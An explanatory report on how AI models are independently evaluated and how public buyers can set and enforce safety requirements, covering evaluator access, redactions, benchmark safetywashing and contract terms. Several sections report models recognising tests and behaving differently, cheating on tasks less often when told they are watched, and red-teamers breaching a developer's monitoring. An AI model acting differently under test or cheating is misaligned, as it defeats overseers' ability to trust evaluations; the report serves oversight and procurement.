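METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, has had deeper access to a developer than any other outside evaluator. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors. Anthropic therefore shows the evidence to outsiders and lets them publish their conclusions.

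In *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, the Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) describes the access Anthropic gives METR, a third-party evaluator. Six METR employees have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team. They do not see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot block their reports, but it can remove information in categories the two sides agreed in advance, and it has the final say on what falls into them. METR may tell the public how much access it had. Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights, and those at the lowest of its three tiers need its approval to publish.

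In November METR published an estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did before late 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks on the estimate and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

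But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the top that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. For this report, Anthropic could redact anything not already public. That right is broader than the one the October terms describe, perhaps because the work had begun in August.

When a UK House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about the redactions, the company declined on 4 December to share the full report or the missing information. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, wrote, "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work." A city buying a chatbot is unlikely to get more access than the committee did.

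METR's conclusions can still be useful to a buyer. On 20 October it published a review of Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by acting against human intentions. METR agreed that the risk was low, 春夏冬 reports, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such damage, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. After seeing the unredacted evidence, METR also concluded that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public version suggested. A certificate would have recorded only a pass, but from METR's reasoning a buyer can see that the assurance could expire with the next, more capable model.

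### OpenAI's four assessors

In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". The programme OpenAI announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* is narrower. It covers Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each with its own subject.

Transluce rejects the comparison with employees. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week assessment, starting in early December, of whether OpenAI's internal tests catch behaviour such as deception. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and any request for more access, but Transluce takes no payment and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

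OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The second restriction matters little to a buyer who wants to know how a product behaves, since nobody can buy an internal model. It matters more for severe harm, because July's break-in happened during OpenAI's own testing.

Apollo Research has a larger team and more time, with six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). But it cannot publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, according to a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. OpenAI may not demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

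If an OpenAI employee who is not on a pre-approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything substantial. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports a complaint from Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, that assessors also lack access to OpenAI's internal messages. Von Arx argued that outsiders find blind spots by talking to employees. OpenAI replied that no standard for embedded evaluation exists yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list.

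Von Arx's complaint is reasonable, because an employee who knows about a neglected warning is unlikely to share it if the company has to join the conversation.

### Government testers, certifiers and assurance levels

Governments have their own testers, chiefly the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Taxpayers fund them, so they need a developer's cooperation but not its fee. In a survey response to the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI wrote that both bodies and several independent laboratories had worked with it on testing, and that outside assessors had received early and near-final versions of its o3 model. It added that it reports their findings in its own documents "where possible and relevant", so a buyer may learn a government tester's findings only in the developer's words.

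A tester that is independent of the vendor may still be influenced by politics. The US government has bought from Anthropic and fought it in court, and a developer in that position might doubt that a federal tester would be neutral.

Accredited certifiers, such as those that issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, work much more like auditors under Gujarat's old system, because the vendor picks and pays them. A national accreditation body checks the certifier's competence, and a newer standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for firms that audit AI management systems. But Gujarat licensed its auditors too, so a licence gives little protection when certifiers can win customers by being lenient. Energy Star's certifiers also retest products already on the market.

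| Arrangement | Who selects the checker | Who pays | Access | Who can redact or delay | What a buyer may see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR covers its staff; Anthropic provides equipment and computing | Close to that of an employee | Anthropic can redact agreed categories | METR's redacted reports |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves individual staff | Transluce covers its staff; OpenAI provides equipment and computing | Selected models, tests and records | OpenAI can ask for redactions and delays | A redacted report on released models |
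| Government institutes | The government, if the developer agrees | Taxpayers | Varies; can include unreleased models | Depends on the agreement | Selected findings |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers | The vendor | The vendor | Procedures and records in the part of the business the vendor chose | The vendor usually keeps the full audit report private | The certificate and its scope |

All of these could appear in a bid as "independently assessed". *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), from AVERI, a non-profit led by former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage, proposes four AI Assurance Levels to tell such checks apart. At level 1, an auditor makes a time-limited check with restricted access, much like the outside evaluations that developers already allowed. Level 4 would involve continuous verification strong enough to detect deliberate deception and to support a treaty between rival countries. AVERI recommends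 level 1 as a baseline for developers of the most capable models and level 2 as the next goal for the leaders among them.

The scale would help a buyer with no technical staff, who could ask for a level instead of reading a contract between OpenAI and Transluce. But a level only describes how deep a check went, so the law or contract that adopted the scale would still have to specify who chooses the auditor, who pays, and what the auditor may publish. Without those rules, a vendor could shop for a lenient level 2 audit as easily as a factory shopped for a clean report.

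### Are there enough qualified people?

Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, has warned that access is not enough without expertise and repeatable tests, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Expertise is scarce, but there are so few leading developers that auditing them would take relatively few people. METR's November assessment took about 28 person-weeks. Repeating it every quarter at five developers would take roughly 550 person-weeks a year, or about 12 full-time staff. That assessment covered only one question, so adding biological risk, cyberattacks and the security of the models might require a hundred people or more. The Pentagon's certification scheme, by contrast, needed enough assessors for tens of thousands of companies.

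Small teams can also find a lot. METR reports that one of its employees spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities. A similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, by one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, found more.

The scarcity of auditors is a better objection to requiring deep audits of every AI product. A city could not find an auditor like METR for its parking-fines assistant, and it doesn't need one to check whether the assistant's answers are right.

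### Trade secrets

Developers have good reason to worry about leaks, since evaluators such as METR also work with their competitors. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers probed METR's systems. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive. Because of the risk of leaks, Anthropic withholds the architecture of its models, but it says it will share details when they matter to a risk assessment.

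Secrecy does not always weaken the published result. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers an earlier exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. The November assessment was harder to publish because it examined how a company speeds up its own research, which a competitor would want to know. An error rate or the success rate of attacks on a safeguard reveals much less.

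When the evidence must stay secret, a second reader could check the evaluator's work. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is a start, but that committee belongs to the organisation being assessed. A government institute with suitable security could read the same findings and confirm publicly that the redactions do not hide evidence against the conclusion. Like a back-check, this would mean the buyer does not have to trust one evaluator completely.

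### What honest checking costs

In Gujarat, the new audit fee was 88% higher than the average factories had been paying. The old audits were cheaper in large part because auditors left work undone. AI buyers should likewise expect a real audit to cost considerably more than the cheapest certificate.

Small vendors cannot absorb the cost of an audit as easily as large developers can. Suppose a firm sells its assistant to 20 cities for $15,000 a year each, and an audit costs $60,000. The audit would take a fifth of the firm's annual revenue. The firm could leave the market, as the Pentagon feared its small suppliers would, and the cities would have less choice.

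Much of that cost is avoidable, because dozens of small vendors may build on the same model. Evaluators could examine the model once, at the developer's expense, and each vendor would then pay only for a check on what it added, such as instructions, data and filters. The cities could also share the bill through a joint contract like the one Royall proposes, so that the vendor would not be paying its own examiner. If 200 cities joined, a $60,000 audit would cost each one $300.

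### Can an evaluator afford to disagree?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is understaffed, has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke, and is too close to the people it assesses. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

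METR's record is better than that suggests. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It found the company's evidence inadequate, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". It agreed with the conclusion only because of other evidence, including its own tests. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would not have published those criticisms.

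Still, METR has never had to tell the public that a model Anthropic wanted to sell was too dangerous. Anthropic does not fund METR, which had raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August. But METR relies on Anthropic for access, which Anthropic could decline to renew after a damaging report. METR lacks the protection that auditors had in Gujarat, where factories could not dismiss the auditor they were given.

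Other evaluators are more exposed to pressure from the developers they assess. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for evaluations, and Accenture also helps companies adopt Anthropic's models. Goodfire's work at OpenAI is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A developer that can afford to buy its evaluator has more power over it than any factory in Gujarat had over its auditor.

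Anthropic agrees that evaluators' money should eventually come from a pooled fund or from governments, but neither source exists yet. If developers with combined annual revenue of $100 billion paid only 0.1% of it into a pool, they would raise $100 million a year. A public body could then assign each developer an evaluator for a fixed term that the developer could not cut short. New York's new AI office, which developers will fund, might be able to do this if the legislature gave it the power. There are too few evaluators for the choice to be very random, but the developer would no longer make it.

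The six companies that signed the White House accord will instead hire their own auditors. If each company chooses its auditor, sets the fee and can switch to another auditor next year, the auditors will have the same reason to be lenient as the ones in Gujarat.

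## What should a safety requirement measure, and how should a buyer enforce it?

A buyer should test how the product behaves in the job it will do, retest it when it changes, and make sure a false claim would cost the vendor more than it saves. Written policies are easier to fake than test results and provide less information about harm. Test results can also mislead. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that could detect an emissions test, and many AI models can now detect a safety test, so buyers also need evidence from real use.

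This approach works best for common failures such as wrong answers. A buyer can't wait to see whether a model contributes to a disaster, so it has to judge the risk of severe harm to outsiders from tests of the underlying model and from how carefully the developer works.

### Policies, processes or results?

A city that worries about wrong answers on parking fines could ask the vendor for several kinds of evidence:

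| What the buyer measures | Example | How a vendor could fake it | How well it predicts harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | A promise to test every version | Write the document and ignore it | Poorly |
| Process | Records of tests and of the faults staff fixed | Stage the records, or run weak tests | Fairly well, if the process works |
| Test result | 96% of 500 answers correct | Choose easy questions, or tune the product to known ones | Well, if the test resembles real use |
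| Outcome in use | The share of residents who got a wrong answer | Fail to look for errors | Best for common harms, but too late for disasters |

Outcomes are the obvious measure of safety where harm is frequent, but they are very weak evidence where harm is rare. A model with a 10% chance each year of contributing to a disaster would still have a clean record in nine years out of ten.

Evidence about a developer's processes can be more useful than tests of the model. Apollo Research argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself, for example on whether the developer's monitoring covers every place the model runs. Testing the finished product can't reveal whether it does. Developers also combine several kinds of evidence. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a mix of fixed tests, monitoring, and audits that try to provoke bad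 behaviour, and explains where each falls short.

### Safety scores that mostly measured ability

Many buyers will see test results from benchmarks, standard sets of questions or tasks that let anyone compare models. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether safety benchmarks measured anything different from general ability.

They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of ability, in subjects such as mathematics and medicine, and put them on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from one model to the next:

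ability = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here z₁ is a model's standardised score on the first test and w₁ is that test's weight. This single number captured about 71% of the variation in the models' scores. Finally, they ranked the models by ability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings matched:

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
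| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoids stereotypes when the facts are unclear | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful conduct in text adventure games | −0.50 |
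| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

Tests of ability correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA looked like two more tests of ability. A developer could raise scores on both by training a bigger model and advertise the gain as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues called this safetywashing.

A score that tracks ability can still be useful to a city that wants correct answers about permits, whether they come from safety research or a bigger model. But the score is poor evidence that a model will use its ability well. On the sycophancy test, for example, more capable models generally did worse.

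Later work has complicated the finding. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025, and found that the link with ability depends on how one calculates the score. One benchmark, R-Judge, shows a model 571 records of AI agents at work and asks which were unsafe. Its headline score, F1, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

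F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 correlated at 0.76 with scores on a test of general knowledge, while the share of harmless records that a model classified as harmless correlated at only 0.16.

A program can also outscore real models on F1 without examining the records. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, for an F1 of 0.69. Five of the 21 real models scored lower. A buyer could make the same mistake by counting only dangerous answers, because an assistant that refused every question would pass.

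The three benchmarks that most of the models completed also ranked the same 18 models differently. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, came first on AgentHarm but recognised only 4% of R-Judge's harmless records as harmless. AgentHarm measures how little of a harmful task an agent completes, so a weak model can look safe because it attempts the task and fails. Wang and colleagues don't regard the disagreement as a fault, since the benchmarks test different behaviour, but it lets a vendor choose the benchmark on which its product scores best.

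One benchmark developer interviewed for *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) thought companies publicised safety benchmarks partly for public relations, and another worried that the benchmarks gave "a false sense" of safety. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) concludes that users lack clear guidance on what a score implies about real-world safety. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a European Commission review that identified nine systemic problems with AI benchmarks, including the risk of gaming. Before setting a pass mark, a buyer therefore needs to know which failure in its own work a low score would predict.

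### Volkswagen and the models that recognise a test

American regulators approved new cars partly by running them through a fixed driving routine on rollers. Volkswagen's software detected when a diesel car was on the rollers from signals such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the full pollution controls only then. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

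In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. Two Volkswagens emitted 5 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, while a BMW generally met it. Volkswagen blamed technical faults until September 2015, when it admitted using software that reduced emissions during official tests, because regulators were threatening not to approve its next models. The scandal cost the company more than €30 billion. Repeating the official test would not have exposed the software, because the cars would have passed every time.

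AI models can often recognise a test too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that this has become more common and could let dangerous capabilities go undetected before release. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found that all 12 models studied could tell tests from real use well above chance, and that the newest model from each of three leading developers did it best.

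The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment on a single task, in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when told that the task was measuring its behaviour. The previous version's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

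OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, they compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for significantly raised or lowered its results, depending on whether the description was right.

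Outsiders often can't tell how much a given product's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. Anthropic reported that awareness of a test shaped a real choice in 43% of its audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the company published little about whether the model then behaved better or worse. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment because the model it was testing appeared to recognise the test.

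Since the error can go either way, a buyer can't correct for it by subtracting a few points from every score. The buyer needs to check what the product does in real use, as the road test did for Volkswagen's cars. Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to deceive, but a model can learn similar behaviour in training without anyone intending it. A gap between test and use is still a reason to reject the product, even though it doesn't prove fraud.

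### Testing the product that people will use

A test result applies to one version of a model in one set-up. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points depending on the test's format. A vendor's score from a multiple-choice test could therefore be a poor guide to the safety of an assistant that writes its own answers, searches the city's website and follows the vendor's hidden instructions. The buyer needs to test the complete assistant, with its search and hidden instructions in place.

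The best safety test uses real users' questions. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took ChatGPT conversations with personal details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and had an unreleased OpenAI model write the next reply. They used the share of bad replies to forecast the share after release, then checked the forecast against the actual results. The models also classified these conversations as tests about as rarely as they did conversations in real use.

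For banned content whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time. Tests built from deliberately difficult prompts were right 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The method was less good at forecasting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, its forecasts were no better overall than assuming the model would misbehave as often as its predecessor. The worst forecast predicted 1.7 cases of one kind of cheating per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Realistic tests are therefore good at showing whether a new version is better or worse, but a buyer still has to monitor the product after installing it.

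A city can apply the same idea to its own records of what residents ask. However, most vendors run the product on their own or a supplier's computers, so they could see the questions as soon as the city uses them. The city should therefore keep a large stock of questions and use new ones each time.

Repeat tests also need enough questions to reveal a decline. Suppose an update cuts an assistant's accuracy from 95% to 90%. If the city asks 500 questions before the update and 500 after, the drop is about three times the difference that chance alone would typically produce, so the city would probably notice. With 100 questions each time, the drop is only about 1.3 times that difference, and the city could easily mistake it for chance.

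The buyer can run the test on an update before it reaches residents only if the vendor gives advance notice, which GSA's federal clause does not require. Incident reports reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI built new tests from the failures of a model it had paused internally, and found that doing better on those tests led to safer behaviour in use. A buyer can likewise build a test from every serious mistake its vendor reports. But fining vendors for each report would discourage them from looking for problems, so a contract should punish hiding incidents instead.

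### Safety cases

A buyer could also ask the vendor to set out all its evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have long written safety cases. In a 2024 course project, Nicolai proposed that governments use them when buying AI, because they make the developer answer "How do you know that your system is safe enough?"

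The format is good at exposing weak assumptions. A vendor might claim that fewer than one parking question in 100 leads a resident into a fine. The claim holds only if the test questions resemble real ones, the graders marked the answers correctly, the city is using the version that the vendor tested, and staff catch the errors they are supposed to catch. If these conditions are independent and each is 95% likely to hold, the chance that all four hold is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. A questionnaire would record four reassuring answers without showing how much doubt remains.

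Safety cases can also become hollow. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and found that the people responsible for it had assumed the aircraft was safe and treated the work as paperwork. An AI vendor writing a safety case to win a sale would have an even stronger reason to start by assuming its system is safe.

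A full safety case makes sense for the developer of a powerful model, because expert evaluators can challenge the argument. A city buying a parking assistant would get most of the benefit from two pages that state the main claim, the evidence for it, and what would prove it wrong.

### When faking pays

Suppose a vendor can save an amount *c* by faking its compliance. The buyer has a probability *p* of finding out, and the vendor then loses *L*. Honesty costs the vendor *c*, while faking costs it *pL* on average. Faking therefore pays when:

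*c* > *pL*, or *p* < *c*/*L*

If a vendor saves $2 million by faking and would lose $10 million if exposed, honesty is cheaper only when the chance of detection is above 20%. If each check has a 10% chance of exposing the vendor, two independent checks give a 19% chance (1 − 0.9²) and three give 27%, so the buyer needs three. Different kinds of checks help more than repeats of the same one, because repeats may not be independent. The same software would have beaten all of Volkswagen's laboratory tests.

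A vendor rarely has enough to lose from a single small contract to deter it from cheating. Suppose a firm sells its assistant to 20 cities for $15,000 a year each and could save $60,000 by skipping a proper audit. If one city catches it and cancels, the firm loses $15,000 a year, so it could come out ahead even if it were certain to be caught. If that city tells the other 19 and they all cancel, the firm loses $300,000 a year, and any chance of detection above 20% makes skipping the audit unprofitable on average. Sharing results among buyers can therefore deter cheating more cheaply than suing.

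A harsh penalty can also hurt honest vendors who fail a test by bad luck. If *q* is the chance that the buyer wrongly punishes an honest vendor, honesty is more profitable than cheating only when *p* is greater than *c*/*L* + *q*. With a 5% chance of error, the 20% threshold becomes 25%. A good contract would therefore let a vendor fix a failed product and reserve the worst penalties for deliberate lies.

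Buyers can increase the vendor's loss by terminating the contract, demanding repayment, or holding the vendor liable for false statements. Termination takes away future profit, but the threat isn't credible if the buyer has no other supplier, as the Pentagon found with its small contractors. Repayment adds past fees to the loss. A buyer that pays quarterly in arrears can withhold unpaid fees instead of having to recover them, which matters when the vendor is a start-up that might go bankrupt. Liability for false statements can add much more, but vendors often cap their total liability at about a year's fees, so the contract has to exempt deliberate falsehoods from the cap.

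The formula describes a vendor that weighs its chances. It applies less well when a sales team exaggerates to meet a quarterly target, or when a model behaves differently in tests than in use without the vendor knowing. Penalties still give the vendor's managers a reason to look for these problems.

### What regulators do about false AI claims

The US government can sue contractors that lie to it under the False Claims Act. Most other buyers depend on their own contracts and on regulators that police deceptive advertising. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the attorney general of Texas have all brought cases over what companies said about their AI:

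| Company | Claim | Regulator's objection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia and Global Predictions, 2024 | AI helped them give investment advice | SEC: they did not use AI as they described | Penalties of $225,000 and $175,000 |
| DoNotPay, 2024 | A "robot lawyer" | FTC: it had not tested whether the service matched a human lawyer | $193,000 |
| Pieces Technologies, 2024 | Severe errors in fewer than 1 in 100,000 hospital summaries | Texas: the figure was probably inaccurate | No fine; must explain its figures |
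| Evolv, 2024 | AI scanners detect weapons and ignore harmless items | FTC: the claims were false or unsupported | No fine; some schools could cancel |
| Workado, 2025 | Detects AI-written text with 98% accuracy | FTC: 53% accuracy on general text in an independent test | No fine; must have evidence for its claims |

The Evolv case shows how a false safety claim can hurt the people a buyer is trying to protect. The FTC described a school where Evolv's scanner missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used in a stabbing. The settlement let some schools cancel their contracts, which probably helped them more than a fine paid to the government would have.

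These penalties are too small to deter a large vendor. If a company saved $2 million by making a false claim and expected to lose $200,000 if caught, it would profit even if it were certain to be caught. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, though it can seek penalties if the company later breaks the resulting order. Publicity may hurt more than the fine, particularly for a firm that sells to schools or hospitals.

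The cases also show that a regulator can disprove a claim like "98% accurate" on a given test more easily than one like "we take safety seriously". A buyer should therefore get figures in writing, along with the test that produced them. The risk of a lawsuit also gives vendors a reason to say less, so the buyer should reject bids that omit the figures.

### A one-page sample requirement

In *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*, Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026) recommend combining minimum requirements and scored criteria with conditions that the buyer checks before accepting the system. They have not tested the scheme in practice, but it suits an AI assistant. The sample below contains only minimums and checks, but a city could also award points for accuracy above the minimum.

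1. **Product.** The supplier names the model, its version, and the instructions, data and filters added to it. It records which version gave each answer and keeps the records for a year.
2. **Entry test.** Before award, the buyer puts 500 unpublished questions, drawn from what residents ask, to each shortlisted product. A product must answer at least 95% correctly. An unnecessary refusal counts as a wrong answer. A supplier that fails may try once more, with new questions.
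3. **Severe harm.** The supplier provides the latest independent test results on whether the underlying model helps with weapons or cyberattacks, including unfavourable results. It names the tester and whoever paid for the test.
4. **Changes.** The supplier gives 14 days' notice before changing anything named in line 1, and lets the buyer keep the old version for 60 days. It may fix an urgent security flaw immediately if it tells the buyer the same day.
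5. **Repeat tests.** Every quarter, without warning, the buyer scores 250 answers to new questions and 250 answers that residents have already received. The product must get 95% right overall and 92% right with residents. The buyer may also test after any change.
6. **Incidents.** The supplier reports serious wrong answers, data leaks and unauthorised actions within 72 hours of learning of them, including those at other customers. The buyer charges no penalty for an incident that the supplier reports on time.
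7. **Failure.** The buyer pays quarterly in arrears and withholds payment after a failed test. If the product does not pass within 60 days, the buyer may end the contract and pay nothing for the period since the last pass. The supplier helps to move the service elsewhere.
8. **False statements.** A senior officer signs the supplier's answers. If the supplier knowingly lies, or designs the product to behave differently in tests, the buyer may recover all fees and losses without a cap, and may tell other buyers.

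The entry test's 95% mark separates good products from mediocre ones fairly reliably. A product that is right 97% of the time would pass on about 99% of attempts, while one that is right 92% of the time would pass on fewer than 1%.

| Line | Gap it should close | Main cost | Effect on small vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Product | Evidence that belongs to a different version | Record-keeping | Small, if the model's developer identifies its versions |
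| 2. Entry test | Figures that a buyer cannot interpret or compare | Staff time | Helpful, since a good product needs no expensive certificate |
| 3. Severe harm | Buyers who never ask about harm to outsiders | Little, if results exist | Excludes firms whose model nobody has tested |
| 4. Changes | Updates that make a tested product worse | Running two versions | Heavy, since they may not control the model |
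| 5. Repeat tests | Products that do better in tests than in use | Staff time | Small |
| 6. Incidents | Silence that could mean anything | Monitoring | Moderate |
| 7. Failure | Standards that a buyer cannot enforce | A replacement supplier | Late payment strains their cash |
| 8. False statements | Policies that a vendor does not carry out | Legal negotiation | Could bankrupt a dishonest firm, and may frighten honest ones |

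Staff time is the buyer's largest cost. If two employees each spend two minutes on every answer, one round of 500 answers takes about 33 hours. Testing three finalists and then retesting the winner four times a year takes 233 hours, or $14,000 at $60 an hour. That is less than 5% of a $300,000 contract but almost the whole value of a $15,000 one. Twenty cities could share the work for $700 each. If each city also scored 50 answers to local questions in every round, it would spend about $2,100 in total, though 50 questions would reveal only serious local problems.

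Line 4 is the hardest for small vendors to meet. A firm that builds on another company's model can't keep the old version running once the developer withdraws it. The buyer could instead let the firm pass on the developer's notice and allow the buyer to leave the contract without charge if the new version fails, which protects residents almost as well. A small firm may also refuse line 8 unless the contract makes clear that an honest mistake doesn't count.

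Line 3 is the weakest protection. A city would learn from it how often attackers got dangerous help from the model, but the city has no sound basis for setting a limit, and its vendor couldn't fix the model anyway. A government testing institute or a large group of buyers could set a pass mark for every product built on the same model. Until one does, line 3 will exclude only suppliers that have no results.
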